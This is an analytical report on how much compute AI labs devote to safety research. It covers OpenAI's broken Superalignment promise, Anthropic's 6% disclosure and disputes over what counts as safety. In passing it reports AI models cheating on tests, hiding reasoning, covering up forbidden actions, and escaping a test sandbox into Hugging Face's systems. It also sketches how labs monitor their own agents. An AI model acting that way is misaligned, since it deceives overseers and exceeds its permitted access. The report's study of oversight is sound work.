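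Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promise was potentially worth more than $1 billion. By the same backward calculation as before, a fifth of OpenAI's fleet in mid-2023 was about 22,000 H100-equivalents. At about $2 an hour each, they would cost $390 million a year, or $1.6 billion over four years. The valuation therefore fits 0.2C every year better than 0.2C in total. This is weak evidence of what people had in mind, because the fleet size and the price are both rough and the reporters may have valued the promise in another way.

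The team's research plan fits a late schedule better. Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an automated researcher and then run it at a large scale, so they would have needed the most compute near the end. But none of Kahn's sources described OpenAI adopting such a schedule, and the team would have had to last until the fourth year to benefit from it.

### Whether OpenAI broke the promise

The team lasted just over ten months, so its 1% to 2% can be compared only with the first year in the table. If OpenAI owed the team 20% that year, it provided between a twentieth and a tenth of that amount. If it owed 5%, it provided between a fifth and two fifths. If it meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, 1% to 2% was roughly on schedule.

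The gap between the sources' range and an even spread of 0.2C is smaller than the comparison with 5% suggests, because OpenAI was adding chips throughout the first year. If its compute grew steadily, tripling every year, 0.05C a year would average about 3% of the company's compute over the team's ten months and fall to about 2% by May 2024. If the four sources were describing the team's last months, the top of their range would almost match an even spread.

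Even with the same correction, the compute the sources reported falls short of the larger promise. An allocation of 0.2C a year would average about 12% over the ten months and would still be about 8% at the end, at least four times what the sources reported.

Counting other teams' compute, as Kwon argued, could also close some of the gap. To reach 5% in the first year, other teams would have needed to use 3% to 4% of OpenAI's compute for superintelligence alignment, which is possible. To reach 20%, they would have needed 18% to 19%, which is hard to believe when OpenAI was refusing extra chips to its main alignment team.

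OpenAI also has until July 2027 to keep its promise. Suppose it promised only 0.2C in total, the Superalignment team used 0.01C to 0.02C, and nobody else has contributed anything since. OpenAI would still have to provide 0.18C to 0.19C, or about 0.7% of the 27C it would have in the fourth year. If all safety work counts, as Kwon and Altman maintain, the company could provide this much without any special effort.

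OpenAI therefore broke its apparent promise, in the opening lines of its announcement, to give the new team a fifth of its 2023 compute. It may well keep the much smaller promise that a legally defensible reading of the announcement supports. Altman's 2024 post, however, left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, the post commits OpenAI to a fifth of all its compute, and no public evidence suggests that safety work has come close to that.

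### What a checkable promise has to specify

A company could avoid most of these disputes by promising a specific number of H100-equivalent hours. By the fleet estimate above, 0.2C was roughly 200 million H100-hours. If OpenAI had promised that figure, the meaning of "secured" would not have mattered, and OpenAI could not have met the promise by handing over the same number of older, slower chips.

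Unlike a promise of a fixed amount, a promise of a percentage of current compute grows with the company. But outsiders can check it only if the company also discloses its total compute and says whether that includes the chips that serve customers.

The promise also needed interim deadlines. Because its only deadline was four years away, OpenAI could disband the team after ten months without clearly missing any target. OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, so it could have promised a quarterly minimum. The team would then have known by the autumn of 2023 whether it was getting its share.

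A company that promises compute for safety research should define which work counts, in terms it can't widen later. If it promises the compute to a team, it should specify what happens to that compute if it closes the team. If it promises the compute to a research problem, it should give examples of work that would count and work that would not, such as the ChatGPT testing that OpenAI's 2023 announcement treated as separate.

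Finally, the company has to commit to providing the compute, not just to considering requests for it. Kahn's account of the refused flex requests shows that a team may have permission to ask for more chips and still receive none. The company should therefore report both the budget it gave researchers and the chip-hours they used.

### Later promises

No other major lab appears to have made a comparable promise. Anthropic's figure of 6% for July 2026 doesn't commit it to any share in later months, and EconoTimes calls it a snapshot of how the company divided its resources. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a separate 20% figure that OpenAI gave in August 2026 for the extra compute needed for new monitoring.

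In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight, but no commitment to a share of compute.

Outsiders have proposed minimum shares of compute for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capabilities research. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that labs commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, rather than by a set date. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. A lab could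 make this commitment now without giving up any chips immediately, much as OpenAI could in 2023 when it gave itself four years.

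## What have AI companies disclosed about their own safety compute?

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work had used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July. At its spending rate that quarter, this was $23 million to $32 million of compute, about 40 to 50 times the high estimate for its six alignment projects of 2026. Anthropic counted conservatively, so a broader definition of safety would give a higher share. One week of data is not enough to tell whether 6% is typical. OpenAI has published figures for several parts of its compute, but not enough to calculate the share that goes to safety.

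### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published the figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley reported that the company proposed measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic described its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements. According to EconoTimes, it suggested that a lab could use compute figures to reserve a share of compute for safety work or limit the share available to AI research agents.

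The 6% is for the week of 13 to 20 July and is a share of compute that excludes the chips serving customers. Anthropic's IPO filing helps convert it into a share of all compute. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

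Research therefore took more than half of Anthropic's compute, at least until June. The estimate for the six published projects assumed half, so if research took 70%, those projects used an even smaller share of Anthropic's research compute than estimated.

You's figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter is about $760 million a week. The table shows what 6% of research compute would be if research accounted for 50% or 70% of that amount.

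| Research's share of all compute | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute in the week | H100s running all week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | $23 million | 50,000 |
| 70% | 4.2% | $32 million | 69,000 |

These amounts are probably somewhat high, because Anthropic's spending was growing quickly and the quarterly total includes some infrastructure besides compute.

The press reports give two of Anthropic's counting rules but don't explain how it sorted individual jobs into safety and non-safety. Anthropic may have sorted them by the team that ran each job. If so, the 6% leaves out safety work by other teams, such as engineers who filter dangerous material out of training data, and includes any non-safety work by the safety teams. Sorting jobs by purpose would avoid both errors, but someone would have to judge the purpose of a very large number of jobs.

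Anthropic did use AI for a similar task in the same publication, to measure how much of its research Claude performs. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, IT之家 reported, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. A lab could sort compute jobs in the same way, but errors would matter more because one misclassified training run can use more compute than thousands of small experiments.

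### Two readings of a 12% figure

Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, which the press reported in two incompatible ways. IT之家 reported that safety's share rises to about 12% if the calculation covers only AI-driven research. EconoTimes instead reported that AI-driven research accounted for about 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure wouldn't measure safety's share.

IT之家 is probably right, because its report appeared within a day of the announcement and gives much more detail about the measurements. However, the other reading would fit Anthropic's suggestion of limiting the share available to AI agents, since a lab would need to know that share to limit it.

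If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute. If it had used more, safety's 12% share of it would exceed the 6% of all research compute that safety received. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research work and leading about 26% of it, so "AI-driven" would have to mean something narrower than research in which AI takes a substantial part.

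If AI-driven research means the work that Claude led, and that work used 26% of research compute, then safety would have used 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and about 4% of the rest. Safety researchers may hand more of their work to agents than their colleagues do. But even if they don't, the same gap could appear if the biggest training runs, which are mostly for capabilities, fall outside the AI-driven category.

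### Two rules that lower the 6%

IT之家 reported that Anthropic describes its figure as conservative because it excludes work that improves both capabilities and safety. For example, if a reinforcement learning run taught Claude to write better code and also to stop cheating on the tests for that code, none of the run's compute would count as safety.

The rule excludes mixed work from safety compute but not from total research compute, which lowers safety's share. If a tenth of research compute went to mixed work, counting all of it as safety would raise that share from 6% to 16%, and counting half would raise it to 11%. Anthropic hasn't said how much mixed work it does, so outsiders can't correct the figure.

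Some people who want to limit capabilities research support a rule like this. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield argue that it is better to count harmless work as capabilities research than to leave work that speeds up AI progress outside a limit. They also want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid the label. A company that wants to look responsible has a similar incentive to describe ordinary research as safety work, and Anthropic's rule makes that harder.

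But the rule works only when someone notices that a project has both purposes. If researchers study a model's reasoning for safety and their results later help colleagues train a better model, the original experiments may still count as safety. So 6% is a cautious estimate, but the true share could be lower.

Anthropic also left out the compute for its safeguard classifiers. Dean and Larsen's example of a lab's disclosure shows how much this could matter. In it, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, other research takes 4%, and safeguard classifiers take another 4%. If all the other research is for safety, safety's share of research compute is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Adding the classifiers to both the numerator and the denominator gives 8 ÷ 72, or 11%.

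These percentages are an example, not a measurement of Anthropic, but they show that classifiers could nearly double the figure while using only a small part of a lab's chips. Including classifiers would also make the figure harder to interpret, because they run more when customers use the product more. Safety's share could then rise during a busy month even if safety researchers had the same chips as before.

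### What one week could hide

Anthropic calls its measurements a snapshot, and a full year of data might look quite different from the one week it measured. Training new models probably causes the largest swings, and these can change safety's share without any decision about how important safety is. Suppose a final training run took 30% of research compute during the measured week, and safety teams had 6% of the total. If the run then ended and its chips were divided among the teams in proportion to what they already had, safety's share would rise to 8.6%. If no such run was under way that week, and one later took 30% of every team's chips, safety's share would fall to 4.2%.

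A safety project would have to be very large to have the same effect. At $2.74 per H100-hour, Anthropic's research used between 139 million and 194 million H100-hours that week. Gemma Scope 2 took an estimated 120,000 H100-hours, so doing all of it that week would have raised safety's share by less than 0.1 percentage points. Raising the share from 3% to 6% would have taken at least 35 projects of that size in the same week.

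Safety testing before a release or the response to an incident might use enough compute to make a one-week snapshot unrepresentative. The safety tests that dominated OpenAI's Astra reinforcement learning experiments that summer began on 20 July, the last day of the week Anthropic measured. A snapshot of OpenAI's safety compute from early July could have been very different from one taken two weeks later.

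Anthropic chose which week of data to publish, and it made that choice two months later. Nothing suggests it picked a flattering week, but a company with many weeks to choose from easily could. IT之家 reported that Anthropic hopes to publish more data and plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements.

Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if labs agree to slow down. Such a change could be misleading. In an example from Dean and Larsen's proposal, a slower pace cuts capabilities research from 64% of all compute to 19% and raises other research from 4% to 11%. Safety's share of research compute would rise sixfold, from about 6% to 37%, but safety researchers would have less than three times as much compute as before. Most of the compute taken from capabilities research would go to serving customers.

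### Cheap projects and a large total

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, and its published projects support this. The compute it used for safety in the measured week would have been enough for more than a thousand projects like its weak-to-strong study with Claude agents, which cost $18,000.

The caution is fair, but it makes the 6% harder to explain. If typical safety projects are so cheap, most of the $23 million to $32 million must have gone to something else, possibly monitoring Anthropic's own agents. IT之家 reported that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August, when an automated system checked agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000.

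A rough calculation suggests this monitoring is too small to explain the total. If a monitor with 100 billion active parameters processed 5,000 tokens for each of a billion decisions a month, it would perform about 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, that would take 700,000 H100-hours a month, or about 160,000 a week. Safety work used at least 8 million H100-hours in the measured week, so monitoring would account for at most about 2% of it, even if Anthropic counted monitoring as safety research.

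Unpublished experiments on Anthropic's largest models are a more likely explanation. The week's safety compute would cover at least 370 reinforcement learning runs at 22,500 H100-hours each, the high estimate for one run on a commercial Claude model, or more than 6,000 AI agents working around the clock at $22 an hour each. A company that trains and tests models every few months could plausibly use that much, and it wouldn't have to publish much of the work.

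Compute is a poor guide to effort, as Anthropic also cautions, and an alternative is to count people or publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an outside analysis of what labs publish, found a strong downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's output. Its author acknowledges that safety research may not have fallen relative to other research, because people who work on products such as Claude Code may have started publishing more. Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, so the trend is weaker evidence than a measurement of compute would be.

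The distinction between compute and effort should matter less as agents take over more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute. If a person spends a week designing a test, that effort hardly appears in the compute records, but if an agent designs it, all of the agent's tokens do. Safety's share of compute could therefore rise just because safety researchers start using more agents.

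### What other companies have published

OpenAI has released several figures in 2026 that bear on safety compute: how much AI its median researcher uses each day, how much extra compute its new monitoring needs, and where most of its Astra reinforcement learning compute went for two and a half weeks of the summer. Each covers something different from Anthropic's 6%. The daily use figure covers all researchers, most of whom presumably work on capabilities. The monitoring figure, about 20%, is extra compute for the work that OpenAI monitors, not a share of research compute.

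The reinforcement learning figure comes closest, but an outsider would also need to know what share of OpenAI's research compute those experiments used. If they used 10%, and 60% of that went to testing the new measures, this work alone would match Anthropic's 6%, but if they used 2%, it would come to 1.2%. When US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 what percentage of its compute went to safety research, the company replied without giving a percentage.

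For Google DeepMind and Meta, outsiders have trouble estimating even the lab's total compute, because they have to guess its share of the parent company's chips. Even if DeepMind disclosed how many chip-hours it gave to safety, the percentage of its compute that went to safety would still be uncertain by a factor of two.

Labs sometimes respond to each other's disclosures. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the equivalent record for his company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan notes that labs rarely share this kind of data.

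Two labs may find it harder to exchange figures for safety's share of compute in this way, because they would have to agree on what counts as safety as well as how to measure it. According to IT之家, Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and says that comparisons between labs would need common methods and independent checks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers. Regular reports would be far more informative than a single week's figure.

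### Comparing Anthropic's 6% with OpenAI's 1% to 2%

Anthropic's figure looks three to six times as high as the 1% to 2% that insiders reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Much of this gap arises because the insiders reported a share of all OpenAI's compute, while Anthropic's figure is a share of only part of its own.

| | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Anthropic's safety work |
|---|---|---|
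| Period | July 2023 to May 2024 | One week of July 2026 |
| Work covered | One team of about 25 people | Everything Anthropic classed as safety |
| Source | Four people who worked on the team or closely with it | The company |
| Share of research compute | 2%–4% | 6% |
| Share of all compute | 1%–2% | 3%–4.2% |
| H100-equivalents | 1,900–3,900 | 50,000–69,000 |

If half of OpenAI's compute went to research, as the table assumes, Anthropic's share of research compute was 1.5 to 3 times as high.

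The rest of the gap could arise because OpenAI's figure covers only the Superalignment team, while Anthropic's covers the whole company. OpenAI had other people working on safety in 2023 and 2024. If they used as much research compute as the Superalignment team did, OpenAI's total was 4% to 8%, with Anthropic's 6% in the middle of that range. The two figures therefore can't show which company gave safety a larger share.

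The difference in computing power is much clearer. Anthropic's safety work in July 2026 used at least 13 times as much as the Superalignment team had. Most of that increase reflects how quickly AI companies have added chips. If a company's total compute tripled each year for two years, a team whose share stayed the same would have nine times as much.

The sources of the two figures also had different reasons for giving them. The OpenAI figure comes from people who had worked on or with a team that was short of chips, and they may have remembered its share as lower than it was. Anthropic was promoting its own plan for a slowdown and had an interest in appearing open and careful. It could also check its own records, so it was much better placed to know the true figure.

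## Which uses of compute count as safety?

People disagree about at least five uses of compute: training that makes a model both safer and more useful, interpretability research that may also improve models, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguard classifiers, and monitoring of a company's own AI agents. A lab that counted all of them could report a safety share several times as large as a lab that counted none, even if the two used their chips identically. The 20% figure that OpenAI gave for its new monitoring in August 2026 is a share of the inference compute being monitored, not of all OpenAI's compute, and it does not measure research.

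### One ledger, several shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal for audited disclosures with an invented ledger of one lab's compute. Nobody disputes the ledger's numbers because they are invented, so if people calculate different safety shares from it, they must be defining safety differently.

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
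| Serving customers, with the data later used for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

"Other research" is research that does little to make models more capable. The next table assumes that all of it is safety research. The last row adds the assumption, not in the original example, that a tenth of capabilities research makes models safer.

| What counts as safety | Share of what | Result |
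|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11% |
| Other research, classifiers and a tenth of capabilities research | Research compute and classifiers | 20% |

The highest share is five times the lowest, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of Anthropic's whole fleet spans a factor of two. Counting the classifiers raises safety's share of all compute from 4% to 8%, the same increase as if the lab had doubled its safety research.

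Smaller classification choices change the estimate less. Dean and Larsen add the 2% of customer data used for training to the lab's capabilities total because it helps improve the next model. Including it in research compute lowers safety's share only from 5.9% to 5.7%.

### Training that makes a model safer and more useful

A coding model that cheats on its tests is unsafe because it deceives its users, and it is also bad at coding. Training it to stop fixes both problems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was applying its alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. It said it was improving the models that score answers so they notice unsafe behaviour, training models to be honest about what they have done, and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in the scoring. All of this can happen in a training run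 that also teaches the model new skills.

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* argues that capabilities and alignment research are neither separate nor opposed, because many projects advance both. In 2022, for example, OpenAI trained models on human feedback so that they would follow people's intentions, which also made them much more useful. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

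Leaving out safety training that happens within a lab's main training run can produce odd results. The compute a safety team uses to develop a method in a separate experiment counts, but the compute used to apply that method in the main run does not, even though that is where the method affects the model people use.

But counting whole runs would be worse, because almost every training run includes something intended to make the model better behaved, and a lab could then call most of its model development safety work. Anthropic avoided this in its 6% figure by excluding mixed work.

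A compromise is to count only the extra compute that the safety part requires. Suppose 10 of the ledger's 64 percentage points for capabilities research are reinforcement learning of this mixed kind, and the safety part accounts for 5% of that compute. Safety's share of research compute would then be:

- 5.9% if the lab counts none of the mixed runs
- 6.6% if it counts only the extra compute
- 20.6% if it counts the runs in full

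The middle figure is the most informative, but a lab may struggle to calculate it because it would have to know how much compute the run would have taken without the safety part. Some safety changes also take no extra compute. If researchers change a scoring rule to penalise dishonesty, for example, the model may become more honest in a run of the same length.

### Interpretability that may also improve models

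The case for counting interpretability as safety has become stronger in the past year, at least at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now gives more attention to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For example, it looks for signs of misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and investigates why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

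One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who read only a model's written reasoning may therefore miss more, which makes it more important to inspect the model's internal activity.

The argument against counting all of it is that understanding models better can help people build more capable ones. Lindsey's team also does basic research on how models think and how the effects of training carry over to new situations. A researcher who knows why one dataset makes a model honest in unfamiliar situations may also learn how to make a model good at unfamiliar programming tasks. Nobody can tell in advance which experiments will improve capabilities, so a rule that excludes anything useful for capabilities could exclude most of the basic research.

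This dispute probably affects a compute estimate less than the others do, because reclassifying even a project as large as Gemma Scope 2 would barely change Anthropic's share for the week it measured.

Interpretability tools could use much more compute once a company runs them all the time. OpenAI's new monitoring includes small classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. Developing such a classifier is research, but running it on every token is part of operating the model.

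### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a well-defended network. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. This definition includes testing whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not testing how well it can carry one out. Anthropic offers the definition as part of its advice on designing tests, not as a rule for counting compute.

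What the lab does with the result is a better guide to whether compute counts as safety. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It then extended its monitoring from training and evaluation runs to all of Astra's work with tools. There is a good case for counting a test as safety work when it leads directly to a new safeguard.

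A lab would run many of its safety tests even if it cared only about performance. A high score on a hacking test also shows that a model is good at programming and long tasks. To find out the most a model can do, testers may give it better tools, more attempts or extra training, which can also make it more capable. Dean and Larsen classify evaluations as internal inference, which they divide according to whether it significantly helps capabilities. Two labs could follow that rule in good faith and still put the same hacking test in different categories.

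Tests that are called safety work because of their purpose can still be dangerous. Constantin reported that OpenAI models being tested for offensive cyber skills escaped from their isolated environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

A single set of tests need not take much compute. If a model with 100 billion active parameters made a thousand attempts and generated 10 million tokens in each, the set would take about 5,600 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, or $15,000. A lab would need to run more than a thousand such sets to match Anthropic's safety compute for the week it measured. These tests would add much to a lab's safety total only if the lab ran them constantly, or if it also counted the training that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities.

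### Safeguard classifiers

Safeguard classifiers protect people directly, so a measure of everything a company spends on safety should include them. They also run on chips that the company could otherwise use to serve more customers or train better models. But running a classifier doesn't produce new knowledge, so it fits poorly in a measure of safety research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes a similar distinction, listing isolated environments for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for models used inside the company, and protection against misuse and misalignment for models available to the public. Classifiers that check customers' conversations belong to the last group, while Anthropic's published 6% figure covers only research compute.

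In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers", designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In January 2026, it reported that a redesigned version added about 1%. The new version checks every conversation with a method that uses very little compute, and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

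In the invented ledger, classifiers take 4% of all compute and serving customers takes 21%, including the data later used for training. The classifiers' overhead is therefore 19%, close to Anthropic's older figure. If the overhead were 1%, the classifiers would take only 0.2% of all compute, and counting them as safety would raise safety's share from 4% to 4.2% instead of to 8%. A real lab would also run classifiers for other kinds of misuse, so its total overhead could be higher than 1%.

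Under the broad definition, a lab that made its classifiers more efficient would appear to have cut its safety work by almost half, even if the new ones blocked just as many attacks. The safety share would also depend on how popular the lab's products were. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, compute for serving customers rises from 19% to 51% of the total, and compute for classifiers from 4% to 11%.

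### Monitoring a company's own agents

OpenAI introduced its new monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools, as well as all other tool use by Astra. Small classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use more compute to check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat the safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

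OpenAI estimated the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and said it varied substantially between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* instead described it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The 20% comes on top of the inference being monitored, so even if a cluster ran only that inference and its monitoring, the monitoring would use about a sixth of the cluster's compute. If the cluster also ran other work, the share would be smaller.

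By the earlier rule of thumb, generating an answer takes 2 of the 10 operations per parameter that a reinforcement learning run uses for each token. If OpenAI's 20% refers to operations, monitoring adds 20% of 2, or 0.4 operations, which is 4% of the run's total. If it refers to chip-hours, monitoring adds a larger share, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. For example, if utilisation is 10% for generation and 40% for everything else, generation takes half of the run's chip-hours, and monitoring adds 20% of that half, or 10% of the total.

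Monitoring's effect on OpenAI's total compute depends on what share of that compute is monitored inference, which OpenAI has not published. If that share were 10% before the new system, monitoring would add about 2% to the total.

How monitoring is classified could still change a safety share considerably. Suppose the ledger's 64% for capabilities research includes 20 percentage points for monitored inference and 4 points for the monitoring itself. Counting those 4 points as safety would double safety's share of research compute, from 5.9% to 11.8%.

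There are good reasons to count monitoring as safety compute. It can stop a model from causing harm during training, before any customer has used the model. It is also expensive, and according to Constantin, OpenAI told reporters that it would not bill customers for monitoring. The alerts may give alignment researchers examples of real misbehaviour to study, although studying them is a separate use of compute.

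Most monitoring is part of running powerful models safely, not research into how to make them safer. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If a run can't go ahead without monitoring, it makes sense to count the monitoring as part of that run's compute. If monitoring counted as safety research, a lab could also raise its safety total by doing more capabilities research, since every additional run would need monitoring.

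Safety measures can also leave chips unused. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Any chips this left unused would count as idle, not as safety, in Dean and Larsen's ledger.

### Counting doubtful cases as capabilities

Westover and Sheffield propose a definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities research. They wrote it for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit how much compute companies use to improve their models. The definition has to slow AI progress substantially, withstand relabelling, and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a project, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

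The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield prefer to make exceptions, because companies could use the compute left over under a limit on capabilities research to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. But if the exceptions proved too hard to judge, they would consider dropping the ones for narrow safety work and narrow product development. Even research that is clearly about safety would then count toward the limit.

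They favour strictness because an auditor who wrongly classifies a large training run as safety research lets the lab keep improving its models outside the limit. Wrongly classifying a safety project as capabilities research only uses up a little of the lab's allowance. They also consider work that uses little compute too small to matter, so nobody would need to argue about how to classify a project like Anthropic's $18,000 weak-to-strong study.

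Dean and Larsen take a similar approach, but their threshold is less clear. They first define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Later they describe other research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, and safety-related internal inference as having no "significant" ones. An interpretability project that helped capabilities slightly would count as capabilities compute under the first definition, but might not under the later descriptions. Westover (2026) is more permissive still in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, asking for safety work that doesn't improve capabilities "too much".

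Dean and Larsen say that the exact definition isn't very important, as long as companies can't use the exempt compute to make large gains in capabilities. That is reasonable for limiting capabilities research, but not for measuring safety's share of compute. If a reviewer reclassified 4 of the ledger's percentage points from capabilities research to safety research, capabilities research would fall by only about 6%, from 64 to 60 points, while safety research would double.

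Research that falls outside a strict definition of capabilities also isn't necessarily safety research. In Westover and Sheffield's scheme, narrow product development can fall outside the limit, but designing a better shopping assistant does nothing for alignment. A company that reported all its non-capabilities research as safety research would overstate its safety work, even if it had classified every capabilities project correctly.

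Regulators face the same problem with safety claims in general. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena points out that the European Union's AI Office has to enforce rules that depend partly on companies' own definitions, which are hard to compare. Lena proposes a public classification of the choices companies make, such as what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing, without requiring them all to choose the same way. A lab could similarly report the compute it uses for mixed training, dangerous-capability tests, classifiers and monitoring on separate lines. Readers who disagreed about what counts as safety could then each calculate the safety share from the same figures.

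## Why can outsiders not find the true share?

Outsiders can't calculate safety's true share of a lab's research compute because they can measure only the projects that the lab describes in public. Those projects set a minimum, but the only certain maximum is close to all of the lab's research compute. Chip purchases, electricity use and counts of papers barely narrow this range. Insiders can narrow it more, but they may not know both their own team's compute and the company's total. The evidence can still rule out a few extreme claims, such as that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team 20% of its compute.

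### A floor without a useful ceiling

A lab uses some of its safety compute on work it publishes and the rest on work it doesn't:

safety share = (published + unpublished) ÷ research compute

Outsiders can estimate the compute for part of the published work and for none of the unpublished work. They get the lowest possible share by assuming that everything they can't see is zero. They get the highest by assuming that safety received all the compute not known to have gone elsewhere:

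floor = published safety compute that outsiders can estimate ÷ research compute

ceiling = 1 − (compute known to have gone to other work ÷ research compute)

Research compute is itself an estimate, so both limits are safest when calculated with its largest plausible value.

To lower the ceiling, an outsider has to identify compute that went to something other than safety. Final training runs are the easiest to identify, but they accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Much of the rest goes to experiments because, as Epoch AI points out, frontier labs have many plausible research directions to test. Labs publish little about their capabilities experiments, which keeps the ceiling high. Their secrecy about safety research likewise keeps the floor low.

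Suppose two labs each use 1 billion H100-hours for research in a year and publish identical safety papers.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety work | 200,000 H100-hours | 200,000 H100-hours |
| Unpublished safety work | 9.8 million H100-hours | 149.8 million H100-hours |
| True share for safety | 1% | 15% |
| Outsiders' floor | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Outsiders' ceiling, if final runs took 10% | 90% | 90% |

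The labs could also have the same number of chips, the same electricity bill and the same number of authors on their papers. Reading the papers more closely wouldn't help, because the labs differ only in work that neither has described.

Lab B would probably publish more in practice, since it does fifteen times as much safety work. But an outsider can turn published work into an estimate of the total only by knowing how much of its safety compute a lab publishes:

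safety share = published share ÷ fraction of safety compute published

This fraction is 2% for Lab A and 0.13% for Lab B. Two real cases suggest how much it varies. Anthropic's six projects took 0.0006% to 0.006% of its research compute. The company estimated that all its safety work took 6%, so the six projects took 0.01% to 0.1% of its safety compute. At OpenAI, the GPT-4 autoencoder took 0.04% to 0.9% of the Superalignment team's compute. That range allows for OpenAI having had less computing power in 2023 than the earlier estimate assumed, because Epoch AI estimates that its computing power quadrupled, not tripled, in both 2024 and 2025.

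Applying these fractions to a third lab gives a very wide range. Gemma Scope 2 took an estimated 120,000 H100-hours, about 0.0014% of what a million H100-equivalents supply in a year. Safety's share was about 0.15% if that project used 0.9% of Google DeepMind's safety compute, and about 14% if it used 0.01%. Both estimates leave out other published projects, so even this range could be too narrow.

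### Why so much of the compute is hidden

Labs withhold some safety work to protect trade secrets or to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers measures to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The public version omits proprietary information, details that could help attackers and preliminary analyses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows similar omissions from the company's risk reports, for example to protect its training methods. Knowing how Anthropic trained a classifier may help an attacker defeat it, but outsiders need the same kind of detail to estimate how much compute safety work uses.

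Commercial secrecy also hides work that helps both safety and capabilities. A lab that finds a training method that makes a model more honest and better at coding has a reason to keep it from competitors. One commenter discussing *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the analysis of labs' publications, wrote that frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models. The analysis also mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

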